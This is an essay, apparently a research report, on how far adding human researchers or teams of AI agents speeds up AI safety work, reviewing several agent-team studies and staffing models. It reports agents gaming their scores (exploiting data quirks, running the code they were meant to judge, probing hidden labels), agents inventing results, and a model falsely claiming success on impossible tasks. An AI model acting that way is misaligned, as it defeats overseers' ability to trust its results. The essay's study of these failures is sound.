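In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem from AI safety itself. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale imitation of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A weak model stands in for the people and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A stronger model then trains on those labels. The researchers want it to perform as well as if the labels had been correct, instead of copying its teacher's mistakes. They score each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

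PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% then has a PGR of 0.25.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents worked for 800 agent-hours over five days and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

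The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and analysed the results without a set procedure. Each had its own computing environment, but they posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR in return. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels accordingly and retrained the student.

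The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents in several ways. The agents started with the researchers' code for existing methods, and they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned old ones. The agents also spent more time. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, the two spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The result is still good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a safety problem with a clear score.

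Wen and colleagues also tested how much the agents gained from dividing up the work. In the main run, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another nine agents received no directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, puts the undirected agents' final PGR at almost triple the human result, or a little under 0.7. The two groups were the same size, so the difference in PGR probably comes from overlapping work, although luck may explain part of it. A manager can therefore raise λ by assigning people or agents to different approaches.

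In earlier trial runs, more detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. They did less well with a fixed sequence of steps because they could not run a small test of a doubtful assumption before starting a full experiment. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas for them in advance. Many of the ideas were similar, and many that sounded sensible did not work. Agents made the best use of one another's findings when each had a full copy to browse rather than a search tool. Wen and colleagues compare this to the way researchers who read widely find connections that a targeted search would miss.

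The agents' best method carried over to two new tasks. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on checking computer code, twice the best human result. Their second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production training. In both accounts, the researchers warn that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

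The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. A larger group of agents would have more chances to find a trick that nobody catches, so part of any measured gain from adding agents could be false.

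The study does not measure λ, because both groups had nine agents. A run with a single agent would help to estimate it. If λ were 1, one agent would need all 800 hours, or about 33 days, to match the nine. If λ were 0.5, it would need only about 270 hours, or 11 days, and would use a third as many agent-hours. A run with 100 agents would also have to compare times rather than scores, because a score of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement.

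Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. That would require a λ close to 1 and very little time spent on steps that must happen in sequence. Even on this small problem, each training run took up to two hours, so an agent had time for at least 40 runs in succession, each informed by the last. A thousand agents with five hours would have far more runs in total, but they might get through only two or three rounds of learning from the results.

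### Up to 1,024 agents against a deadline

The widest range of team sizes comes from a test of software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program that they could run but not read, and asked them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agents had six hours and no internet access. Hidden tests measured how much of the original's behaviour the new program reproduced. The researchers used the five hardest of the 200 programs in an existing benchmark, and tried the largest team only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

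| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The gains across all five programs were less regular. Going from one agent to eight added hardly anything, and the largest gain came between eight and 32.

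These scores don't give a reliable estimate of λ, because any score with a maximum flattens however productive the extra agents are. If the share of tests passed measured progress, going from one agent to 1,024 on pandoc would imply a λ of only 0.07. But even a perfect score would have implied only 0.16, because 100% is less than three times the single agent's 34%. The remaining tests are also probably harder than the ones a single agent passes, which is an effect of β.

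The results are different when measured by time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint. Teams of 32 and eight first reached 30% at the 60-minute and 90-minute checkpoints, and the single agent took between two and six hours. If the 128 agents took about half an hour, they were four to 12 times as fast as one agent, which gives a λ of between 0.3 and 0.5.

Even this estimate is probably too low, because the agents did not all start together. Zhan and colleagues launched one every 30 seconds during the first hour to reduce collisions. About 60 of the 128 agents had started by the half-hour mark, and an average of about 30 were working during that half hour. Using 30 agents instead of 128 in the calculation gives a λ between 0.4 and 0.7. That is close to the range researchers usually assume, but it is based on one program and a few widely spaced checkpoints.

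These comparisons hold time constant, so larger teams use more agent-hours. Adjusted for the gradual launch, the totals on pandoc were about 4,800 agent-hours for 1,024 agents, 700 for 128 agents and six for the single agent. The last eightfold increase in team size therefore took about 4,100 more agent-hours and gained four percentage points.

Most systems of this kind have a lead agent that assigns tasks to the rest and can become overloaded. In Agensh, every agent has the same instructions and chooses its own work. Each agent announces its plans, records failed approaches so that others don't repeat them, and merges its finished code into the shared program. With 128 agents, some began choosing reviewers with relevant experience, and pairs worked out a standard procedure for merging code that others copied. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' work. These practices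 kept the coordination problem behind Brooks's law from overwhelming the larger teams.

Anthropic has run a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) includes tests of teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. When 100 agents had to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check, about a dozen became intermediate leaders, although the agents had only messaging tools for organising themselves. On a task that involved a knowledge base, the same model's team did not form this layer of leaders.

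### The same amount of work, alone or in a team

A team of agents that works for six hours uses far more computing power than one agent does in the same time, so it may do better simply because it has done more thinking. Zarov and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of teamwork. They trained a mid-sized model to work in teams, in which a chief agent can recruit up to eight specialists. They then compared the teams with a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. They also had eight agents attempt each task separately, with another copy of the model choosing the best answer.

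| Task | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as 8 hires | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21% | 30% | 34% | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 24% | 44% | 45% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19% | 29% | 29% | 28% | 21% | 36% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 28% | 35% | 29% | 24% | 29% | 26% |
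| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48% | 46% | 47% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

On the 11 benchmarks where the largest team beat one agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from using more tokens rather than from having several agents.

Separate attempts did best at finding obscure facts, where one of the eight often succeeded and the model choosing among them could identify the right answer. Teams did better on professional work, which agents can divide into parts. On both software benchmarks in the table, the largest team did worse than a single agent.

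The teams' main advantage was speed. They took a third of the time to reach about the same average score as the single agent with a matched number of tokens. If nine agents work three times as fast as one, λ is 0.5. The true λ could be lower, because the single agent had to use all its tokens and may have reached its final score before they ran out. It could also be higher, because the chief agent did not have to hire all eight specialists.

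Zarov and colleagues also measured how the teams spent their time. On most of the benchmarks, between 26% and 50% of a team's tokens belonged to the longest chain of dependent steps, so the team could be at most two to four times as fast as one agent doing the same work in sequence. Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. That loss alone would reduce λ to about 0.85, so waiting and duplication probably account for most of the remaining reduction. Teams that coordinated very little or a great deal scored below average. Large teams did best when they spent 15% to 20% of their working time on coordination.

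Two other models of similar or greater size each scored lower in these teams than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They had not been trained with this team system, which may explain much of the difference. Either way, a λ measured for one model and one set of tools may not apply to another.

One of the tests, EdgeBench, resembles research more closely, with open-ended research and engineering problems that last up to 12 hours. The single agent led for about the first 24 minutes, while the teams were still hiring and planning. By the end, teams with up to four specialists averaged 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the single agent and 0.181 for teams with up to eight. Extra agents made almost no difference on these problems, even though they used more computing power. However, the model tested is well behind the best available, and a stronger one might make better use of extra agents.

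Zarov and colleagues also estimated how the amount of code grew with the number of specialists, finding an exponent of 0.31 on tasks with a fixed goal and 0.66 on open-ended ones. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and leaving the chief agent out of the count lowers the exponents. Even if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, the method would give an exponent of only about 0.73. The gap between the two kinds of task is more informative than either number. It suggests that a larger group finds more to do when there are many possible approaches, as there are in most research.

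### Three automated laboratories

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) compares parallel and sequential work by automated laboratories on a research task. Each laboratory is a group of agents that reads earlier papers, plans and runs an experiment, and writes up the result. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small model that initially solved 70.2% of a set of 500 mathematics problems.

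| | One laboratory | Three laboratories sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Running time | 51 hours | 42 to 64 hours |
| Cost | $92 | $280 |

Tripling the effort raised the best result by 1.6 percentage points, or eight questions out of 500. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because the best of 120 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 40, even if the methods are equally good.

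The early results favoured the three laboratories much more strongly. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the seven are papers per laboratory, the three had written 21 in total, almost as many as the single laboratory. Working in parallel would then have been no less efficient per paper at that stage, consistent with a λ of about 1. The laboratories later seem to have been running out of improvements to find, so the final scores are weak evidence about λ.

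In another test, Schmidgall and Moor stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers. Its best result levelled off at about 74% after roughly ten papers, compared with 78.2% for the laboratory that could read them. Making more attempts did not make up for being unable to learn from earlier ones. The agents also invented some results, so the researchers had to check the code and output by hand before accepting any score.

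Teams of agents can also be poor value for money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but their scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at the lower level of effort. Vals AI suggests considering paying for one agent to reason for longer instead.

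### Thousands of agents on one proof

The largest groups of agents have worked on mathematics. Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents were active at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. Agents could message others in their group. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another.

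Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the proof is very weak evidence about the returns to adding more agents. The 10,000 agents may have divided up the work, or most may have tried approaches that failed while a few found the proof. A hundred agents might have found it a little later, or not at all.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result. The second team also used a newer model and different tools, so comparing the two projects does not isolate the effect of team size.

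Computer-checkable proofs also suit large teams unusually well. Agents can prove separate parts of a theorem at the same time, and each can rely on the others' results because a program has checked them. In most safety research, researchers have to judge whether a colleague's result is sound before building on it.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether extra agents help, largely because they hold different things constant.

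| Study | Comparison | Held constant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | With and without different starting directions | Nine agents | The gain from dividing up the work |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1 to 1,024 agents | Six hours | The gain from more agents and more computing power together |
| Zarov and colleagues | One agent and teams of up to nine | Number of tokens | The time saved by working in parallel |
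| Schmidgall and Moor | One laboratory and three | Papers per laboratory | The gain from tripling the effort in similar time |
| Vals AI | Single agents and teams | Model and reasoning effort | Whether a better score justifies the cost |

Comparisons that hold time constant are the most relevant to a safety organisation that needs an answer before a deadline. If the organisation has a fixed budget and plenty of time, comparisons that hold tokens constant matter more, and these suggest that a single agent working for longer is often nearly as good as many agents working at once.

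The choice of tasks biases estimates of the returns to extra agents in both directions. Limits on scores make the returns look smaller than they are. Software with a fixed specification makes them look larger than they would be for most research, because the work is easier to divide. An agent can reproduce one feature of pandoc without knowing how other agents will reproduce the rest, and automatic tests can confirm that it works. Nearly all the tasks in these studies are software or have automatic scores, and none tests conceptual work.

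Gains on a single task may also shrink when that task is only one part of a research programme. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it could attribute to AI. By then, the company could run large teams of capable agents. Bottlenecks in other parts of the work may have offset much of the benefit, although Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff.

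### An experiment to test Trammell's ceiling

Experiments with AI agents could test Trammell's theory that the available tools limit how much research effort a field can use at once. If λ were 0.5 at every scale, each tenfold increase in the number of agents would make progress about 3.2 times as fast. If the field could use only 200 agents at once, going from ten to 100 would still have that effect, but going from 100 to 1,000 would make progress only 1.4 times as fast, and adding more would not speed it up further.

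Trammell suggested examining past improvements in the contest to train NanoGPT quickly. AI agents could attempt the same contest in groups of one, ten, 100 and 1,000, all starting from the same point. Training time is a better measure here than a test score because it has no obvious limit near the current record. The experimenter would record when each group reached each improvement and repeat every run several times to allow for luck. Repeating the experiment with better tools for sharing results would show whether the tools raised the ceiling.

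Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Zhan and colleagues come closest. On pandoc, their largest team still did better than the one with 128 agents, so there was no sign of a hard ceiling below 128. But that was the only program they ran the largest team on, and its score was capped. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, running all four groups for a day would cost about $590,000, of which $530,000 would go on the group of 1,000. Without that group, each repetition would cost about $59,000, and the experiment could still measure λ for up to 100 agents but could not find a ceiling above that.

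## What a larger safety workforce buys in different kinds of work

Researchers have tested teams of AI agents almost entirely on tasks with automatic scores, which much of AI safety work lacks. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods, such as mathematical proof. For the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue without ever seeing the answer.

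A problem can be easy to check and still hard to divide among many people. Soares used general relativity as an example of work that one person had to spend years on. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity as conceptual, because others could test its predictions.

### Empirical work

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is a good example of safety work that experiments can check. Teams of five AI agents tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. They tested about 1,600 training methods, each taking roughly 30 minutes on one chip. This work divides easily, because a team working on deception doesn't need to know what the privacy team has found.

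The agents improved their methods against three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, ran simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and repeated the training on larger models. On the unseen benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

Good evaluations are the first resource to run short in this kind of work. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve against, their gains did not carry over to other tests. When a failure is new, or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for it, the agents have no benchmark at all. In such cases, one more person who can design a test may be worth more than several who can suggest training methods.

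Compute runs short next, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If 1,600 training runs last 30 minutes each, they take 800 chip-hours, but if they last a week each, they take about 270,000. Carlsmith mentions a case that would need even more compute. If ordinary pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) turned out to produce models that scheme against their developers, researchers would have to repeat that stage in different ways to find out how to prevent the scheming.

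### Mathematical work

Debate is meant for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and the method's designers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for mathematicians to work out when such methods are guaranteed to succeed and when they are bound to fail.

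Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, described one of these problems, known as obfuscated arguments, to 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and quickly fixed several flaws in the rules, but then found one that no change fixed. A dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither debater could find the mistake, so the judge heard a plausible case with no rebuttal. Irving says the problem is easy to state mathematically but nobody has a good solution.

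Once someone has stated a problem this precisely, many people can work on it separately, and others can rely on the answers they prove. But a proof is useful only to the extent that its assumptions are realistic. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in June 2026, expects its theorems to describe simplified settings, so it also plans to test their conclusions by experiment.

Mathematical work needs little equipment, and AI systems can do more and more of it. They have already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to Reed (2026), a summary of Irving's interview, theory may be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. The scarce input is judgement about which theorems are worth proving. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of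 mathematics.

### Conceptual work

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the model is safe. Much of that evidence comes from experiments, but no experiment can settle how far it applies to a system more capable than any yet tested. Carlsmith counts this judgment as conceptual work, along with developing overall safety strategies and trying to identify how AI might cause a catastrophe.

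Conceptual work is only partly divisible. Twenty people can criticise a safety plan independently, and each may find a different mistake. Writing the plan is harder to divide among them, because its parts share assumptions and a change to one affects the others.

Experienced judgement is the first resource to run short in conceptual research, and people don't agree on who has it. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating such research fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy and politics last far longer than those in physics. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their own field is good. A funder who hires more people for conceptual work may therefore be unable to tell whether the hiring helped.

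In an online discussion about expanding the field to 10,000 people, one participant thought the expansion would do harm, because senior researchers had complained that newcomers with little background were taking up their time, and because large groups tend towards conformity. Another replied that 10,000 people in hundreds of small organisations would not crowd one another and would explore more ideas. Both agreed that the field could not yet make good use of so many people.

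One way round the shortage is to test claims by experiment instead of only debating them. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now do this for some claims about deceptive AI. He also hopes that large amounts of automated empirical research will produce better ways to check conceptual work. A commenter on his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is less hopeful. The commenter argues that AI companies can always fall back on objective measures of capability, such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Alignment research might therefore be inherently harder to automate than the capabilities research it has to keep up with.

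### Can theory be divided?

Soares's view that alignment theory is mostly serial applies best to agent foundations, the study of what it means for a mind to have goals and act on them. Participants in another online discussion accepted this view for the sake of argument and looked for ways to speed up the work. One suggested relieving the leading researchers of every other task, including cooking and lawn-mowing, and giving them experts to consult. This would help, but someone who already spends half of their working time on the problem can at most double their pace.

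Another participant proposed a hundred or even a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that about 1% would succeed. The person who started the discussion objected that this would only run many serial attempts in parallel, and that even a successful team might need decades.

UK AISI's alignment team tries to divide the problem itself. It takes a proposed method, such as debate, and sketches the argument a developer would need to make to show that the method had produced a safe system. The team then tries to state each gap in the argument as a problem that specialists in an existing field could solve. One gap is how to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on this directly, while people working on debate assume that somebody will solve it and continue with their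 own part.

The team's 2025 agenda describes most of its open questions as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers can start on one without waiting for the answer to another. It estimates that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. This approach also reduces the burden of knowledge, because a complexity theorist can work on one of these questions without first learning all of alignment.

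But answering most of the questions may not be enough. The same agenda says that, in theory, debate will not reliably produce honest systems while the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved, so a hundred theorists could settle every other question on the list and still not have a working method. The list is also uneven. UK AISI said when it invited funding applications that it had broken down debate and related methods in more detail than other areas.

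UK AISI has found plenty of people willing to work on separate problems. Its page *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round of its fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 projects, across eight countries, in February 2026. It is too early to tell whether their results will fit together. The government expected to open a second round, but the institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

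Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team have since moved to Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders want different kinds of theorists in one organisation because partial success in one area can fill a gap in another, and such connections are easy to miss. They also worry that if separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is three years away, the groups will have only six exchanges. So even people who think theoretical work can be divided well believe that choosing the parts and combining them requires close contact.

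Money is not the main limit on this kind of expansion. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. It lists a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams among the obstacles to spending money in the field, and admits that its own recruitment may worsen the shortage.

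Irving also told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, where returns have diminished less. Headcounts alone don't support this, since the AI Security Institute, a government body, had the largest technical team in McAleese's count. Resolution's claim that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, is a better argument. If that is right, an additional researcher would contribute more outside the companies. Irving has an interest in this because Resolution is recruiting.

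### Headcount, overlap and serial time together

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a job takes 600 trained people ten years. Three of those years consist of steps that must follow one another, and extra people cannot shorten them. The other seven years shrink as staff increase, at a rate set by λ. With n times the staff, the job takes:

T = 3 + 7 / n^λ

| Headcount | Years needed if λ is 0.6 | Years needed if λ is 0.3 |
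|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,200 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| 2,400 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

If dangerous AI arrives in eight years, doubling the staff is enough to finish the safety work in time at a λ of 0.6 but not at 0.3. The minimum is a λ of 0.49, in the middle of the range researchers use. At Greenblatt's median of 0.55, the larger field would finish about three months early, and at 0.4 it would finish about four months late.

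The funder can influence which column applies, because Davidson and Houlden's exponent is 0.6 if compute increases to match the workforce and 0.3 if it doesn't. Whether the 600 recruits meet the deadline could therefore depend on whether their budget includes compute. The difference between the two exponents doesn't apply to work that needs hardly any compute.

In this calculation, λ must not include time spent waiting for earlier steps, because the three serial years already account for that. Using a λ estimated from whole projects would count some of the waiting twice and undervalue new staff.

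The three serial years are also an assumption, so the next table varies how much of the work is serial while keeping the total at ten years for 600 people.

| Serial years | Twice the staff, λ = 0.6 | Twice the staff, λ = 0.3 | Ten times the staff, λ = 0.6 | Ten times the staff, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
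| 5 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff lets the field meet the eight-year deadline as long as no more than about four of the ten years of work are serial. If λ is 0.3, doubling the staff is not enough even if none of the work is serial. With the same λ of 0.3 and seven serial years, the field would need about 23,000 people to finish in time.

Two different projects can gain the same amount from a doubling of the workforce. An experimental project with one serial year and too little compute (a λ of 0.3) would finish in 8.3 years, as would a theoretical project with five serial years and a λ of 0.6. The experimental project needs more compute, while the theoretical one needs its few central researchers to work faster or someone to find a way to divide the serial work. Nobody has measured the serial share for either kind of safety work, so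 a research manager would have to estimate it by listing the steps of an actual project.

### More staff or more time

If a field can't finish a job by a deadline, it can add people, or someone can postpone the deadline. The figures below show how many people it would take to finish the original job, including its three years of serial work, in a given time.

| Years available | Headcount needed if λ is 0.6 | Headcount needed if λ is 0.3 |
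|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 600 |
| 9 | 780 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,050 | 1,840 |
| 7 | 1,530 | 3,880 |
| 6 | 2,460 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 15,400 | 394,000 |
| 3 | impossible | impossible |

Saving the first year of calendar time takes 180 more people at a λ of 0.6, and saving the fourth takes over 900. At a λ of 0.3, saving the fourth takes more than 6,000. A fairly small number of extra people can therefore substitute for the first year or two, but saving later years takes a very large number.

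If a researcher-year costs $300,000, finishing in eight years instead of ten costs an extra $720 million at a λ of 0.6 and $2.6 billion at 0.3. Two more years before the deadline would also let the work finish in time, without any extra researcher-years, whatever the values of λ and the serial share.

Nobody knows the deadline. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 years from now. With 600 people, the field has a 50% chance of finishing its work before dangerous AI arrives. Doubling the staff raises that chance to 74% if λ is 0.6 and 63% if λ is 0.3. Delaying dangerous AI by two years instead raises it to 70%, so hiring is better than the delay at the higher λ and worse at the lower one. Doing both raises the chance to 94% at the higher λ and 83% at the lower one.

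Safety organisations can hire more people themselves, but slowing AI development would take action by companies and governments. Carlsmith doubts that a long worldwide pause is feasible. Irving, who wants a slowdown to begin now, told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. A funder therefore has to compare a fairly predictable gain from hiring with a small, uncertain chance of a larger gain from advocacy. Some safety research also supports the case for a slowdown, because showing that a popular safety method cannot work would give governments a reason to act.

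A delay also helps only if people use the time. If funders respond to a two-year pause by cutting the safety workforce, or if the field needs to study models that companies have not yet built, safety work will be less than two years further along when the pause ends.

### Why hiring early matters

These calculations assume that recruits arrive fully trained. If they instead follow the three-year training schedule in the earlier example, the job takes longer. With λ at 0.6, the serial steps spread evenly through the job, and the staff doubled at the start, it takes 8.2 years instead of 7.6, so the training delay alone makes it miss the eight-year deadline.

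The order of the work also affects how long the job takes. If the three serial years come first, the recruits can train during them, and the job still takes 7.6 years. If the serial years come last, the field needs its recruits immediately, and the job takes 8.4 years. A funder who expects a theoretical breakthrough to create a lot of experimental work should train people before the breakthrough, because waiting until the work appears would add the training time to the project.

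On this training schedule, someone hired eight years before the deadline adds 5.7 researcher-years after subtracting their trainers' time. Someone hired four years before it adds only 1.7, so halving the time available cuts the contribution by 70%.

This argument depends on a trained researcher's work being as valuable in eight years as it is today. If AI systems are doing most of that work by then, early recruits may have trained for jobs that no longer exist.

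### What automated researchers change

Wen and colleagues wrote that alignment progress was "bottlenecked by human researchers". They had too few people to try all their promising ideas. Agents remove that bottleneck for some kinds of work. Wen and colleagues' nine agents outperformed two researchers on a problem with a clear score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tests how much human ideas still add. Its authors asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to propose training methods for seven of the ten bad behaviours. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. For all seven behaviours, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, in an average of 6.4 hours.

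This comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a more informative comparison, the experimenters started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher was paid $150 an hour, so an organisation could run about 37 agents for the price of one researcher. On problems like these, hiring more people to suggest methods would add very little.

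People had still decided which behaviours to study and which benchmarks to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this division of labour might develop. At first, people would set the targets, judge whether results will hold outside the experiment and make the overall case for safety. Later, the agents would invent new approaches and new measures of success, while people would decide what to fund, much as a grant-making body does.

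That role may be harder than it sounds. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent stores a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some errors are already common. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported success 29% of the time.

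How much automation helps depends on how much checking it creates. In the illustrative ten-year job, if agents could do five of the seven divisible years' work almost instantly, people would still have to do the other two, which consist of choosing problems, designing evaluations and judging results. The job would then take five years. Doubling the human staff would save only eight months at a λ of 0.6, compared with 2.4 years before automation.

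If the agents produce so many results that this human work takes six years instead of two, the job takes nine years, almost as long as without agents, and doubling the staff saves two years. So automation makes extra people less valuable if their part of the work stays small, but they remain valuable if every new result needs careful human attention. Faster thinking by AI systems could also shorten part of the three serial years.

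A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* similarly said that automating alignment is "easy mode" if solving it means spending millions of hours extending work that people already know how to do. The commenter added that more agents may not help if nobody knows what a solution would look like.

### Adding to human work or multiplying it

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online post from 2025, sets out two simple views of how AI assistance and human research combine. If H is the human contribution and A is the contribution from AI, they are:

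additive: progress ∝ H + A

multiplicative: progress ∝ H × A

In the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it. If AI systems do ten times as much as people, doubling the human contribution raises the total by only 9%. In the multiplicative view, AI systems do the research but people direct and judge it, so doubling H doubles progress however much the AI systems do. (Neither figure allows for overlapping work.)

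In the multiplicative view, H is how well people understand the problem, not how many people work on it. Doubling the headcount doubles H only if the new people can judge the agents' work as well as the existing staff can. One reader of the post suggested that AI tools multiply a person's competence, and that some people's competence is negative. If so, someone who can't tell a sound result from a convincing mistake would do more harm with a thousand agents than with one.

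The two views support different hiring policies. On the additive view, AI systems will eventually do most safety research, and what people do now is a small part of the total. If so, funders should pay for compute and for ways to use powerful AI safely, and should hesitate to spend years training people for work that agents will soon take over. The post notes that advocates of a pause often seem to assume something similar, since a temporary pause is most useful if research will be faster later.

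On the multiplicative view, everything people learn now becomes more valuable as AI improves, so a funder should hire early, train people in depth and let them work on ambitious ideas that the next generation of models won't make obsolete. People who only run routine experiments would become unnecessary first.

A critic of the multiplicative view argued that human expertise will not be the bottleneck for long. The critic thought that anyone who wants AI help with a particular problem should work on supervising AI systems before studying the problem itself. Better supervision would let them and everyone else use more powerful models at the same level of risk. The post's author replied that "the same level" has no clear meaning because nobody can measure that risk. The critic answered that a safety team can still say whether two plans worry it equally.

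The critic then listed three kinds of work to do before powerful research agents arrive. The first is work that makes it safe and useful to hand research over to them. The second is work that will be hard for them to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual problems. The third is work that a few years of human effort could turn into something agents can do. UK AISI's attempt to break debate into well-defined problems is an example.

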